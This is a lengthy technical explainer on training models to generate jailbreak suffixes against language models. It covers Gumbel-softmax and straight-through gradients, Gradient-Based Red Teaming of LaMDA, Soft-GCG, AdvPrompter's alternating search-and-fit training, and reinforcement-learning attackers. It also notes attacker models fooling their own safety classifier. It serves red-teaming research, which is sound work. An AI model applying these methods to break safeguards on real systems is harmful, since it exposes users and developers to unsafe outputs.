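In the three-token example, the losses of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0.5. Suppose the loss of a mix with weights $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ is

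$$\mathcal{L}(w)=3w_A+2w_B+0.5w_C-9\,w_Aw_B$$

This invented function matches the true loss at all three real tokens, because the last term is zero unless A and B both have some weight. Its minimum is 0.22, at a mix of 44% A and 56% B. That is lower than the loss of any real token, but hardening the mix gives B, whose loss of 2 is much higher than C's.

The gradient can also have the wrong sign from the start. At the prompter's initial probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true gradient on C's logit is −0.195, so gradient descent makes C more likely. If the attacker instead feeds in a mix with the same weights, without noise and at a temperature of 1, the gradient is +0.129, and descent makes C less likely even though it is the best token.

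The problem may be less severe with real losses, and lowering the temperature reduces it by keeping the mix near a single token. But an attacker can't know how large the gap is without converting the soft tokens to discrete ones and running the target model again.

### Straight-through estimation

Another remedy, straight-through estimation, uses the smooth approximation only for the gradient. The forward pass samples a real token and computes the target model's loss from that token's embedding. The backward pass treats the sample as if it had been a softmax output. Jang and colleagues give a version that uses Gumbel noise. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) points out that the loss then needs to be defined only at real tokens, although it must still be differentiable there.

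The gradient remains biased. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, explain that the basic straight-through method in effect estimates the difference in loss between two tokens from the slope at one of them. If the prompter draws A in the example above, the estimated drop in loss from switching to B is 10, but the actual drop is only 1. The estimate for C is correct at 2.5, so B looks much better than C even though C would lower the loss more.

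GCG uses the same kind of estimate but checks it by running the target model, whereas straight-through training updates the weights from the estimate without checking it.

A later method called ReinMax averages the slopes at both tokens. For A and B here, its estimates would be exactly right on average over many draws, but individual estimates vary more than with the straight-through method. In a small test by Wang and Bui, their standard deviation was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through. Wang and Bui's own variants reduce that variation but add some bias. They tested on autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, with a few discrete variables in the middle, which is a very different setting from choosing tokens from a prompter's vocabulary.

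### First uses in attacks on text

An early example is *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained two models to make a text classifier give the wrong label. One model chose which words of a text to change, and the other chose replacements from a list of 500 common words. Both were trained using Gumbel-softmax, and could then attack new texts without further search. They were less successful than a greedy search, but much faster. The replacements did not depend on one another, so the gradient never had to pass through a chain of generated words.

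*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) applied the technique to transformers with a method called GBDA. GBDA optimises a separate table of logits for each text rather than training an attacker model. The table has one row per position and one column per token, and the method uses penalties to keep the text fluent and close in meaning to the original. GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on a news-classification task from 95.1% to 2.5%, taking about 20 seconds per text. Because a low smoothed loss does not guarantee a successful attack, Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 real texts from the finished table and stopped at the first that fooled the classifier.

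### Gradient-Based Red Teaming

Wichers and colleagues applied the idea to a chatbot in Gradient-Based Red Teaming (GBRT). The target was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA, which also served as the safety classifier during training. As in Perez and colleagues' work, the attacker can write any prompt that leads to an unsafe reply. The target model takes a soft prompt of six tokens and writes a soft reply of four tokens, using Gumbel-softmax at each step. The loss is the classifier's estimated probability that the reply is safe. The gradient passes back through the classifier, the reply and the target model to the prompt.

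Most versions of GBRT optimise the logits of one prompt at a time. One of them adds a realism loss, which penalises prompts to which an ordinary language model assigns low probability. Another gives the classifier only the reply, without the prompt. GBRT-Finetune instead trains a language model to write the prompts, without sending gradients back through that model's decoding steps, and is the closest of these methods to an adversarial prompter.

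Wichers and colleagues took 200 prompts from each method and had the target generate 15-token replies. A separate 8-billion-parameter classifier evaluated the replies. The baselines were a prompter trained by reinforcement learning, following Perez and colleagues, and a set of human-written prompts. The first three result columns below give the share of the 200 prompts that were unique and led to an unsafe reply. Log perplexity is lower for more natural text. Two of the researchers rated coherence from 1 to 5.

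| Method | Judged on reply alone | Judged on prompt and reply | Judged by the training classifier | Log perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 11.18 | 1.73 |
| GBRT with realism loss | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 7.94 | 2.29 |
| GBRT, classifier sees reply only | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 11.28 | 1.35 |
| GBRT-Finetune | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 6.94 | 2.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 4.77 | 5.00 |
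| Written by people | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.56 | not rated |

The basic method mostly learned to fool its own classifier. That classifier rated 71% of the method's prompts successful, but the independent classifier, which was given only the reply, rated 12% successful. Hiding the prompt from the method's classifier during training removed this shortcut.

GBRT-Finetune did slightly better than the reinforcement learning baseline, at 0.19 against 0.12, but the evidence for an advantage is weak. The standard errors are about 0.03 and 0.02, so the difference is a little under twice its own standard error. The GBRT-Finetune result also comes from a single training run. Wichers and colleagues chose its settings after some 500 to 1,000 trials, but tried a grid of 40 combinations for the baseline. However, a run of GBRT-Finetune took about 20 minutes, while the baseline took two hours on more hardware.

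Every prompt that GBRT-Finetune produced was in German, although the target model's training data was mainly English. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the training classifier was less reliable in German and sometimes rated harmless German replies as unsafe. When they translated the replies into English before judging them, the success rate fell from 0.24 to 0.19. The realism-loss version also tended to produce German prompts. Its score of 0.62 comes from a run with German tokens removed from the vocabulary, and it scored 0.44 with German allowed.

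GBRT-Finetune also depended heavily on its prompter's fixed input, a question about how to provoke an unsafe answer. When Wichers and colleagues replaced the question with "Hi", the success rate fell from 0.19 to 0.01, and the reinforcement-learning prompter's rate fell from 0.12 to zero. Neither prompter had to adapt its output to different instructions, which is the main thing an adversarial prompter has to learn.

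Optimising prompts one by one gave much better results than training a prompter, but it took three to five minutes per prompt, or 10 to 17 hours for 200 in sequence. A trained prompter can write more prompts quickly, but the extra ones may not add much. Doubling the reinforcement-learning prompter's sample from 200 to 400 raised the number of distinct successes only from 22 to 24.

Wichers and colleagues also attacked a version of LaMDA with extra safety training. The basic method's prompts still succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 3% for the reply-only version and none for reinforcement learning. They did not try GBRT-Finetune on this model. Separately, they trained the original target to give safer replies to 224 successful prompts, then ran the attacks again. The basic method's success rate fell from 12% to 2%, and the reply-only version's from 57% to 10%.

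### Which limits remain

Newer work has made this kind of optimisation faster and reduced the loss from hardening, but it has mainly searched for individual suffixes. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the Gumbel noise and adjusts the token weights directly. Each step multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on its gradient, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. After every step, the method hardens the suffix, computes its true loss, and keeps the best hardened suffix so far. Biswas and colleagues report higher success rates than GCG and two other gradient-based attacks on five open models. They prove that a plain version of the method converges, but the proof applies to the smoothed loss and doesn't cover the optimiser they used in the experiments.

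Soft-GCG, introduced in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026), keeps the noise and lowers the temperature in stages, from 2.5 to 0.01 in one schedule. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and had a higher success rate. Running ordinary GCG steps afterward did not help, which suggests that little was lost in converting the soft tokens to discrete ones.

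Their measure of success is weak, however, because it counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase. In another experiment in the same paper, GCG suffixes scored 76% on this measure and requests with no suffix scored 39%, but both scored zero on two classifiers that judge whether a reply is harmful. Cakar and colleagues did not run the replies Soft-GCG obtained through such classifiers.

Soft-GCG also did worse on larger models. On Google's Gemma 3 family, its success rate was 58% at 1 billion parameters, 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix requires optimising about 5 million numbers, compared with 640,000 for Llama 2. Cakar and colleagues could not separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of better safety training.

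Less evidence supports straight-through methods in this setting. Cakar and colleagues tried one called PEZ, which replaces each soft token with the nearest real token before computing the loss, then applies the resulting gradient to the soft token. PEZ did worse than their own method at finding jailbreaks.

Several other limits have barely moved:

- **Access.** The attacker needs white-box access, which rules out models available only through an interface.
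- **Vocabulary.** The prompter, the target model and any model used for the readability penalty need a common vocabulary. Guo and colleagues had to train a new language model with BERT's vocabulary to score fluency. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) passes soft tokens to two models at once, which is possible only because they share one.
- **Memory.** Backpropagation has to store the target model's intermediate results. Paulus and colleagues list lower memory use and faster calls to the target among the benefits of avoiding it.
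- **Length.** Both recent methods use suffixes of exactly 20 tokens. Deciding when to stop is itself a discrete choice, and these methods fix it in advance. Wichers and colleagues found that GBRT improved with slightly longer texts: the reply-only version rose from 0.57 to 0.85 when they used nine prompt tokens and six reply tokens. They did not test anything near the 30 tokens of a typical suffix.

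Recent papers train attacker models by other methods. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, whose gradients are not available to outsiders. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) also uses policy gradients, even though it trains against Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier that could supply gradients. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes that have already worked, so this stage needs no gradient from the target model.

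Gumbel-softmax therefore gives a prompter a usable path for the gradient but does not make the gradient reliable. GBRT-Finetune avoided differentiating through the prompter's decoding even for six tokens, so its results are little evidence of whether the full gradient would be stable over 30. Biswas and colleagues guard against unreliable gradients by checking real suffixes and keeping the best, which is easy when the goal is a single suffix. A prompter would still have to learn from the suffix that the search kept, and alternating optimisation does this by training the prompter to imitate it.

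## How does alternating optimisation avoid the problem?

Alternating optimisation trains the prompter in two steps, neither of which needs a gradient through sampling. In the search step, the attacker keeps the prompter's weights fixed and looks for a low-loss suffix for each instruction. In the fitting step, the attacker keeps those suffixes fixed and trains the prompter to write them. The improved prompter then guides the next search. Paulus and colleagues call the full procedure AdvPrompterTrain and its search step AdvPrompterOpt.

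In slides for a talk on the method, Paulus and colleagues distinguish two ways to amortise an optimisation problem. A model can learn by regression, copying solutions that a slow solver has already found, or it can learn directly from the objective, as with Gumbel-softmax and policy gradients. AdvPrompterTrain uses regression, but it starts with no good solutions to copy, and its solver relies on the half-trained prompter to find them.

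### Making the suffix a separate variable

The prompter's original objective puts one function inside another, because the weights determine the suffix and the suffix determines the loss. Paulus and colleagues separate the two by giving the suffix its own variable and adding a constraint that ties it to the prompter:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \min_{q}\ \mathcal{L}(x,q,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q=q_\theta(x)$$

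This is still the same problem, because the constraint allows only one suffix per instruction. The next step is to loosen it. A prompter tends to write suffixes to which it assigns high probability, so $q_\theta(x)$ is roughly the suffix $q$ with the smallest negative log-probability under the prompter, $\ell_\theta(q\mid x)$, which is the teacher-forcing loss for $q$.

Instead of requiring $q$ to equal the prompter's output, the attacker can add a penalty for suffixes that the prompter considers unlikely:

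$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \min_{q}\ \big[\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)+\mu\,\ell_\theta(q\mid x)\big]$$

The weight $\mu$ controls how close the suffix must stay to what the prompter would write. Paulus and colleagues use $\lambda$ for both this weight and the weight on readability, but the two penalties serve different purposes. The readability penalty uses a fixed language model, whereas this likelihood penalty uses the prompter, whose parameters change during training. The penalties start out identical because the prompter begins as a copy of the model that measures readability.

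The problem now splits in two. With the weights fixed, the search step looks for

$$q(x,y)=\arg\min_{q}\ \big[\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)+\mu\,\ell_\theta(q\mid x)\big]$$

With the suffixes fixed, the fitting step updates the weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ell_\theta\big(q(x,y)\mid x\big)$$

The fitting step trains the prompter by teacher forcing on suffixes that are already fixed. The target model's loss on each suffix is therefore constant with respect to the prompter's weights, so it drops out of the objective. The search step uses that loss only to compare suffixes, so it never has to differentiate the loss with respect to the prompter's weights.

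The same device was used earlier to train neural networks. *Distributed optimization of deeply nested systems* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2012) proposed a "method of auxiliary coordinates" for networks with many layers. The method gives each hidden unit's output its own variable for every training example, penalises any difference between that variable and what the network computes, and alternates between adjusting the variables and adjusting the weights. *Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets. Part I* (2017) describes this as a general design pattern and applies it to compressing networks.

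Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang stress that the method can train systems whose parts have no usable derivatives. In one experiment, they trained an autoencoder on images of objects and set parts of both halves by k-means, a clustering method that does not use gradients. They added extra variables only at the two-number code between the halves, much as Paulus and colleagues add one only at the suffix. The error fell much faster than when they trained the two halves in turn without the extra variables.

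### Why the fitting step can treat the suffix as fixed

The derivation seems incomplete because the fitting step ignores one effect of changing the prompter's weights. The likelihood penalty depends on those weights, so changing them can change which suffix the search would choose. A similar omission makes the direct approach fail, because ignoring the jumps in a sampled suffix's loss gives a gradient of zero.

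The omission does no harm here because the penalised objective has no jumps. For each instruction, the objective is the minimum of many smooth curves, one for each possible suffix. Where the best suffix changes, the old and new suffixes have the same penalised loss, so the minimum is continuous, though its slope can change abruptly. Everywhere else, its gradient is the gradient of the current best suffix's penalty. If the search were exact, a small fitting step would therefore be a true gradient step on the penalised objective.

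The three-token example shows both steps. The last two columns add the likelihood penalty to the target model's loss.

| Token | Probability | Loss | Likelihood penalty | Total at μ = 1 | Total at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.51 | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 1.20 | 3.20 | 4.41 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.80 | 5.11 |

At $\mu=1$, the search picks C, and the fitting step then makes C more likely. The gradient on each logit is the token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the chosen token, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31, and the expected loss falls from 2.45 to about 1.95.

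A step of the same size along the exact gradient of the expected loss only reached 2.28. Part of the difference is that the fitting gradient is larger, so the same step size moves the weights further. The fitting gradient has a more important advantage when the best token is rare. When C has a probability of 0.0001, the exact gradient on its logit is about −0.0002. If the search picks C anyway, the fitting gradient is −0.9999, and seven steps of size 1 raise C's probability to about 0.61.

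The penalty weight determines whether the search can pick such a token. If C has a probability of 0.0001, the search picks it only when $\mu$ is below about 0.18. Even in the original example, the search picks A at $\mu=2$ because the prompter already gives A the highest probability. Fitting the prompter to A then makes A even more likely, so the search keeps picking it and training settles on the token with the highest loss. Too strong a penalty therefore reinforces the prompter's existing preferences instead of training it on better suffixes.

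### The search step

An exact search over 30-token suffixes is out of reach, so AdvPrompterOpt builds a suffix from left to right and keeps several unfinished versions, called beams. It works as follows:

1. The prompter reads the instruction, and the search samples $k$ different tokens from its prediction for the first position.
2. The search computes the loss of each one-token suffix and keeps $b$ of them as beams.
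3. For every beam, the search samples $k$ different next tokens from the prompter's prediction, given the instruction and the beam so far.
4. It attaches each token to its beam and uses the target model to compute the loss of each extended suffix.
5. It keeps $b$ of the extended suffixes and returns to step 3 until they reach the maximum length. It then returns the one with the lowest loss.

In their main experiments, Paulus and colleagues use 48 candidates, four beams and a maximum of 30 tokens. The search chooses which beams to keep at random, with probabilities that favour low losses:

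$$P(q)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, a partial suffix with a loss of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely to be kept in a draw as one with a loss of 3, which leaves some chance for a suffix that looks worse now but could improve later. A simpler version keeps one suffix and always adds the best candidate. Paulus and colleagues report that this version often led to poor final suffixes and that beams improved the results significantly.

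The prompter shortlists tokens to test, as gradients do in the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues, so the search needs only the target model's output probabilities. It also works when the prompter and the target split text differently, because the software can convert each candidate suffix to text and pass it to the target.

Two of the reported settings don't fit this description if taken literally. The weight on the readability penalty is 100 against most target models. In the formula for $\mathcal{L}$, choosing a suffix token half as likely would then add 69 to the loss. To offset that, the suffix would have to make every token of a ten-token response about twenty billion times as likely, so the target model would have almost no effect on the search. Presumably the implementation scales the two terms differently.

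The other setting restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 1% of the probability. That would usually leave one token, so the search can't have obtained 48 tokens this way.

### The fitting step and the replay buffer

After each search step, Paulus and colleagues update the prompter eight times. Each update uses a batch of eight suffixes and makes one small change to the weights. Fitting the prompter fully after each step would take longer and could tie it closely to early, mediocre suffixes.

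The suffixes come from a replay buffer, a store of up to 256 results from the current and earlier searches. Reinforcement learning uses similar buffers to learn more than once from the same experience. The buffer in AdvPrompterTrain prioritises suffixes that made the target model comply and those with a low loss. According to Paulus and colleagues, it also keeps the training examples diverse.

Old suffixes remain useful because the target model's weights are fixed. A suffix that had a loss of 0.8 in the first round still has that loss in the tenth, however much the prompter has changed. Only its likelihood penalty becomes outdated, and the fitting step recalculates it.

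The priorities could leave hard instructions underrepresented in the buffer. The training set has 312 instructions, so the buffer can't hold even one suffix for each. If easy instructions supply most of the successful suffixes, those suffixes will tend to crowd out the ones for hard instructions, where the prompter most needs to improve. Paulus and colleagues do not report how the buffer's contents are spread across instructions.

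The updates themselves change very few numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, as many matrices in Llama-2-7B do, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With the rank $r$ of 8 that Paulus and colleagues use, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The scale $\alpha$ is 16, so the correction is multiplied by $\alpha/r = 2$.

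This arrangement saves memory because the prompter and the readability model share one copy of the original weights, and the software switches on the correction to run the prompter. The low-rank correction may also help keep the suffixes readable, since it limits how the prompter can depart from the original model, although Paulus and colleagues mention only the memory saving.

### What a search costs

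Most of the computing time goes on evaluating the target model. The first token requires 48 evaluations. Each of the next 29 requires up to 48 for each of four beams, or 192, so a full suffix takes at most

$$48+29\times4\times48=5{,}616$$

The figure is a maximum because different beams can produce identical suffixes. By comparison, testing all 32,000 vocabulary tokens at each position would take 960,000 evaluations even with a single beam. GCG takes about 256,000 evaluations for each target model in the setup that Jain and colleagues used.

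Paulus and colleagues compare AutoDAN's 2,048 candidates per token with 48 for their own search, and describe this as a reduction of about 40-fold. That figure is right for the single-beam version. With four beams, the search tests 192 candidates per token, and the reduction over a 30-token suffix is about 11-fold.

They also describe the search as about 800 times as fast as AutoDAN, which takes 22.9 minutes per suffix. That would mean 1.7 seconds per suffix, which matches the time a trained prompter takes to write one without any search. The length of the training run suggests that the search itself is slower. Ten passes over 312 instructions make 3,120 searches in a little over 16 hours. That is about 19 seconds per search, including the fitting steps, or roughly 70 times as fast as AutoDAN if the hardware was comparable.

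The rest of the advantage, beyond the 11-fold difference in evaluation count, probably comes from each evaluation needing less computation, because AdvPrompterOpt never backpropagates through the target model. The whole run still involves up to 17.5 million evaluations.

### Does the procedure lower the loss?

If both steps were solved exactly, the penalised objective could never rise, because the search step would choose the best suffixes for the current weights and the fitting step would choose the best weights for those suffixes. The losses and penalties are both sums of negative log-probabilities, so the objective can't fall below zero and its value would have to converge. It could still converge to a poor value, as the example with $\mu=2$ shows.

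In practice, the steps are approximate. Eight small updates won't find the best weights, but they will usually improve the fit. The search is less reliable because it tests a tiny fraction of all suffixes and makes random choices, so a new suffix can be worse than one found for the same instruction in an earlier round. The replay buffer reduces this risk by keeping good suffixes in use, but it does not guarantee that the objective falls.

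The penalised objective also differs from the one the attacker cares about. During training, $\mathcal{L}$ measures suffixes found by the search, but in use the prompter has to write its own. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang show that, under mild conditions, their method reaches a minimum of the original problem if the penalty weight grows without limit, and they note that a related method with a constant weight gives a biased answer. Their proof does not apply to AdvPrompterTrain, which keeps its weight constant and optimises a string of tokens that can't change by small amounts.

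The effect of the constant weight depends on how well the prompter can learn the suffixes. If it could learn every suffix perfectly, it would give each a probability of 1, and the penalty would be zero at any weight. A real prompter uses the same parameters for hundreds of instructions, so it won't learn them all perfectly. If a suffix has a probability above one half, greedy decoding is certain to write it. For 30 tokens, that requires an average probability of almost 98% per token. If the suffix's probability is below one half, the prompter may write a different suffix, with a different loss.

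Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang guard against such a gap by monitoring the original objective on separate validation data. The equivalent test for a prompter is to measure how well its suffixes work when it writes them without the search. Paulus and colleagues evaluate their prompter this way, on instructions outside the training set, so their success rates reflect what the prompter learned rather than what the search can find.

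The scores that the published algorithm uses to choose suffixes include the adversarial loss and the readability penalty, but not the likelihood penalty. The prompter's own probabilities seem to matter only when the search samples candidates, which makes the number of candidates a kind of penalty weight. In the three-token example, a search with one candidate returns whichever token the prompter samples. With two candidates drawn without replacement, C is among them about 29% of the time. A search with all three always returns C, however unlikely it is.

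Expectation-maximisation (EM), a method from 1977 that Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang liken to their own, helps to show why sampling can stand in for the penalty. EM fits a model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between using the current model to estimate the hidden part and refitting the model to those estimates. Here the hidden part would be the right suffix for each instruction, and each possible suffix would receive a weight

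$$w(q)\propto p_\theta(q\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)}{\mu}\right)$$

The suffix with the largest weight has the lowest penalised loss. Training the prompter only on that suffix, as in the derivation above, is called hard EM. Ordinary EM would train it on all suffixes in proportion to their weights. In the three-token example with $\mu=1$, the weights are 0.23 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.46 for C, so ordinary EM would pull the prompter towards C less sharply than hard EM and leave B's probability almost unchanged.

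For a one-token suffix, sampling many candidates from the prompter and keeping one with a probability that decreases as its loss increases approximates the same weights. The prompter's probability for a token determines how often it becomes a candidate, and the beam temperature $\tau$ plays the role of $\mu$. AdvPrompterOpt differs because it draws candidates without replacement and chooses the final suffix by loss alone. Its effective penalty therefore depends on the number of candidates, the number of beams and both sampling temperatures.

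### Tokens the prompter never proposes

Using the prompter to choose candidates reduces the compute the search needs, but it also limits what the search can find. If C is missing from the two candidates in the example, the search picks B. Fitting the prompter to B with a step of size 1 lowers the expected loss to about 2.19, but it also lowers C's probability from 0.10 to 0.088, which reduces the chance that C appears in the next search from 29% to 26%. If C's probability were 0.0001, it would appear in about one search in 2,900.

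Real searches test 48 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary for each beam, or 0.15%. Paulus and colleagues sample them at a temperature of 0.6, which favours tokens that are already likely. In the three-token example, that temperature would reduce the chance of seeing C from 29% to 15%. Skipping rare tokens is usually sensible because most would make the suffix unreadable. But the search can also miss the few readable continuations that would work well and that the prompter has not yet learned to generate.

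The prompter's starting point seems to matter against well-defended models. Paulus and colleagues tested a warm start, in which they ran the search against Vicuna-13B and trained the prompter on the results before starting the usual procedure. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised ASR@10 on unseen instructions from 7.7% to 46.1%. Better initial proposals are a natural explanation, although the warm-started prompter also received more training.

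Game-playing programs use a similar cycle but are less likely to miss options. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration, in which a slow search acts as the expert and a neural network as its apprentice. The paper applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The network plays games to produce positions, and the search looks for a strong move in each. A new network learns to predict those moves and then guides the next round of searches. Silver and colleagues independently developed the same idea in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program.

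In Hex, a search with a trained network suggesting moves won 97% of its games against the same search without the network. The network roughly halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of simulated games instead gave a win rate of only 56%. Later networks, playing without search, also beat the search-based players from earlier in training.

Paulus and colleagues report a similar pattern. With an untrained prompter, AdvPrompterOpt finds worse suffixes than AutoDAN. As training continues, the prompter proposes better suffixes, and AdvPrompterOpt eventually matches or surpasses AutoDAN while testing far fewer candidates.

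Expert iteration has a safeguard that AdvPrompterOpt lacks. Anthony and colleagues explain that their search tries every legal move at least once, so the network can make a move less likely to be explored but can't exclude it. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities for the same purpose. Trying every move is practical in the expert iteration experiments because their 9-by-9 Hex board has at most 81 legal moves and the search runs 10,000 simulations for each decision. Testing every token once at each position of a suffix would take almost a million evaluations, so a prompter would need a safeguard that takes fewer, such as adding a few random tokens to the candidates.

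The two searches also differ in how far they look ahead. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration, a family of methods that repeatedly improve a way of choosing actions, and notes that expert iteration's search improves on the network over several moves at once. AdvPrompterOpt scores each token as if the suffix ended there. Its beam search keeps several candidate suffixes for a while, but it never tests an early token by completing the suffix in several ways and comparing the results.

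Expert iteration also suggests a richer target for the fitting step. Anthony and colleagues trained some networks to predict only the search's chosen move and others to match how often the search explored each move. Both types predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was stronger by about 50 Elo points, enough to win about 57% of games against the first, because it had learned which mistakes mattered less. AdvPrompterTrain fits the prompter to complete suffixes and discards the losses of the thousands of rejected candidates, although those losses could have given the prompter similar information.

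Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, starting both from the same network. Over five runs, expert iteration learned stronger play from the same number of network evaluations, improved at every round and varied little between runs. They attribute the stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the network from adapting too closely to its current opponent. This benefit is largely absent when training a prompter against a fixed target model, because the target does not adapt. The search can still give the prompter a better example than it would have written itself, whereas REINFORCE learns only from the prompter's own samples.

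## Can reinforcement learning train the prompter instead?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts. The prompter writes suffixes, the attacker scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The attacker uses the target model's loss only as a number and never has to differentiate it. Paulus and colleagues tested this as an alternative to AdvPrompterTrain, and it failed. But since 2025, several groups, including one with two of the same researchers, have used it to train attacker models that succeed against well-defended commercial models.

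### Estimating the gradient from samples

In the expected loss, only the probabilities of the suffixes depend on the weights $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta\bar{\mathcal{L}}=\sum_q p_\theta(q\mid x)\;\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(q\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is again an average over suffixes, so the attacker can estimate it from samples. The prompter writes a suffix, the attacker computes the suffix's loss, and the estimate is that loss times the gradient of the suffix's log-probability. This is the policy gradient that REINFORCE uses. The log-probability is a smooth function of the prompter's weights, and the fitting step of AdvPrompterTrain differentiates the same quantity.

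In the three-token example, the derivative of the drawn token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. The derivative with respect to any other token's logit is the negative of that token's probability. If the prompter draws A, the gradient is therefore 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Multiplying by A's loss of 3 gives the first row below.

| Token drawn | Chance | Estimate for A's logit | Estimate for B's logit | Estimate for C's logit |
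|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Weighted average | | 0.33 | −0.135 | −0.195 |

The average equals the gradient of the expected loss, so the estimate is unbiased, unlike those from Gumbel-softmax and straight-through methods. But no single row is close to the average. For A's logit, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1.09, more than three times the gradient, and averaging about 120 draws reduces it to 0.1.

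The table also shows that each update makes the drawn token less likely, even if it is C, the best one, because all the losses are positive. The method works only because it penalizes A more often and more heavily.

The attacker can fix this by subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss before multiplying it by the log-probability gradient. This leaves the average estimate unchanged because the log-probability gradients average to zero. If the baseline is the expected loss, 2.45, drawing C gives estimates of 1.17, 0.585 and −1.755 for the three logits, which strongly raise C's probability. The variance, summed over the three logits, falls from 2.30 to 0.41. Most of the remaining variance is on C's logit, because C is rarely drawn and each draw causes a large update.

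Longer suffixes also make it harder to tell which tokens deserve credit. The log-probability of a 30-token suffix is the sum of 30 terms, one per token, and the update multiplies them all by the same score. If the last five tokens made the suffix work, the update still makes the other 25 more likely, and it takes many more samples to learn which ones mattered. The search in AdvPrompterTrain has less of this problem because it compares different next tokens after the same preceding text.

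### PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a reward, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 method that became standard for training chatbots on human feedback, gets its baseline from a second network, a value model that learns to predict the final reward from the text so far.

PPO also limits how far each update can go. It compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

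$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing further once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. Most implementations add a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of its starting point.

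Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, consider the value model unstable and expensive to train for attacks. They and most later groups use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO has no value model. It makes $K$ attempts at the same task and compares each one's reward with the average for the group:

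$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Suppose there are eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a success more weight when successes are rare.

### The PPO test in the AdvPrompter paper

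Paulus and colleagues trained their usual prompter with PPO against Vicuna-7B. For each instruction, the prompter wrote one suffix and received a reward of 1 minus the adversarial loss. They first tested the set-up on a single instruction, where the loss fell, the value model's predictions improved, and the prompter eventually wrote a suffix that worked.

On the full training set, PPO reduced the loss much less than AdvPrompterTrain did, and the success rate with one attempt did not improve. Paulus and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the prompter chooses among 32,000 tokens at every step, while earlier work that optimised prompts with policy gradients restricted the choice to between 50 and 200. The second is that successful suffixes are rare, whereas a chatbot in ordinary feedback training already gives mostly good answers and only has to learn which are better.

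Neither explanation is entirely convincing. A pre-trained language model gives most of its vocabulary negligible probability, so in practice it chooses among far fewer than 32,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues later had success with an attacker based on Llama 3.1, whose vocabulary is four times as large. As for rare rewards, the reward was 1 minus the adversarial loss, which differs for almost every suffix, so even failed attempts gave the prompter some information. The loss did fall, but small improvements among poor suffixes apparently did not lead the prompter to good ones.

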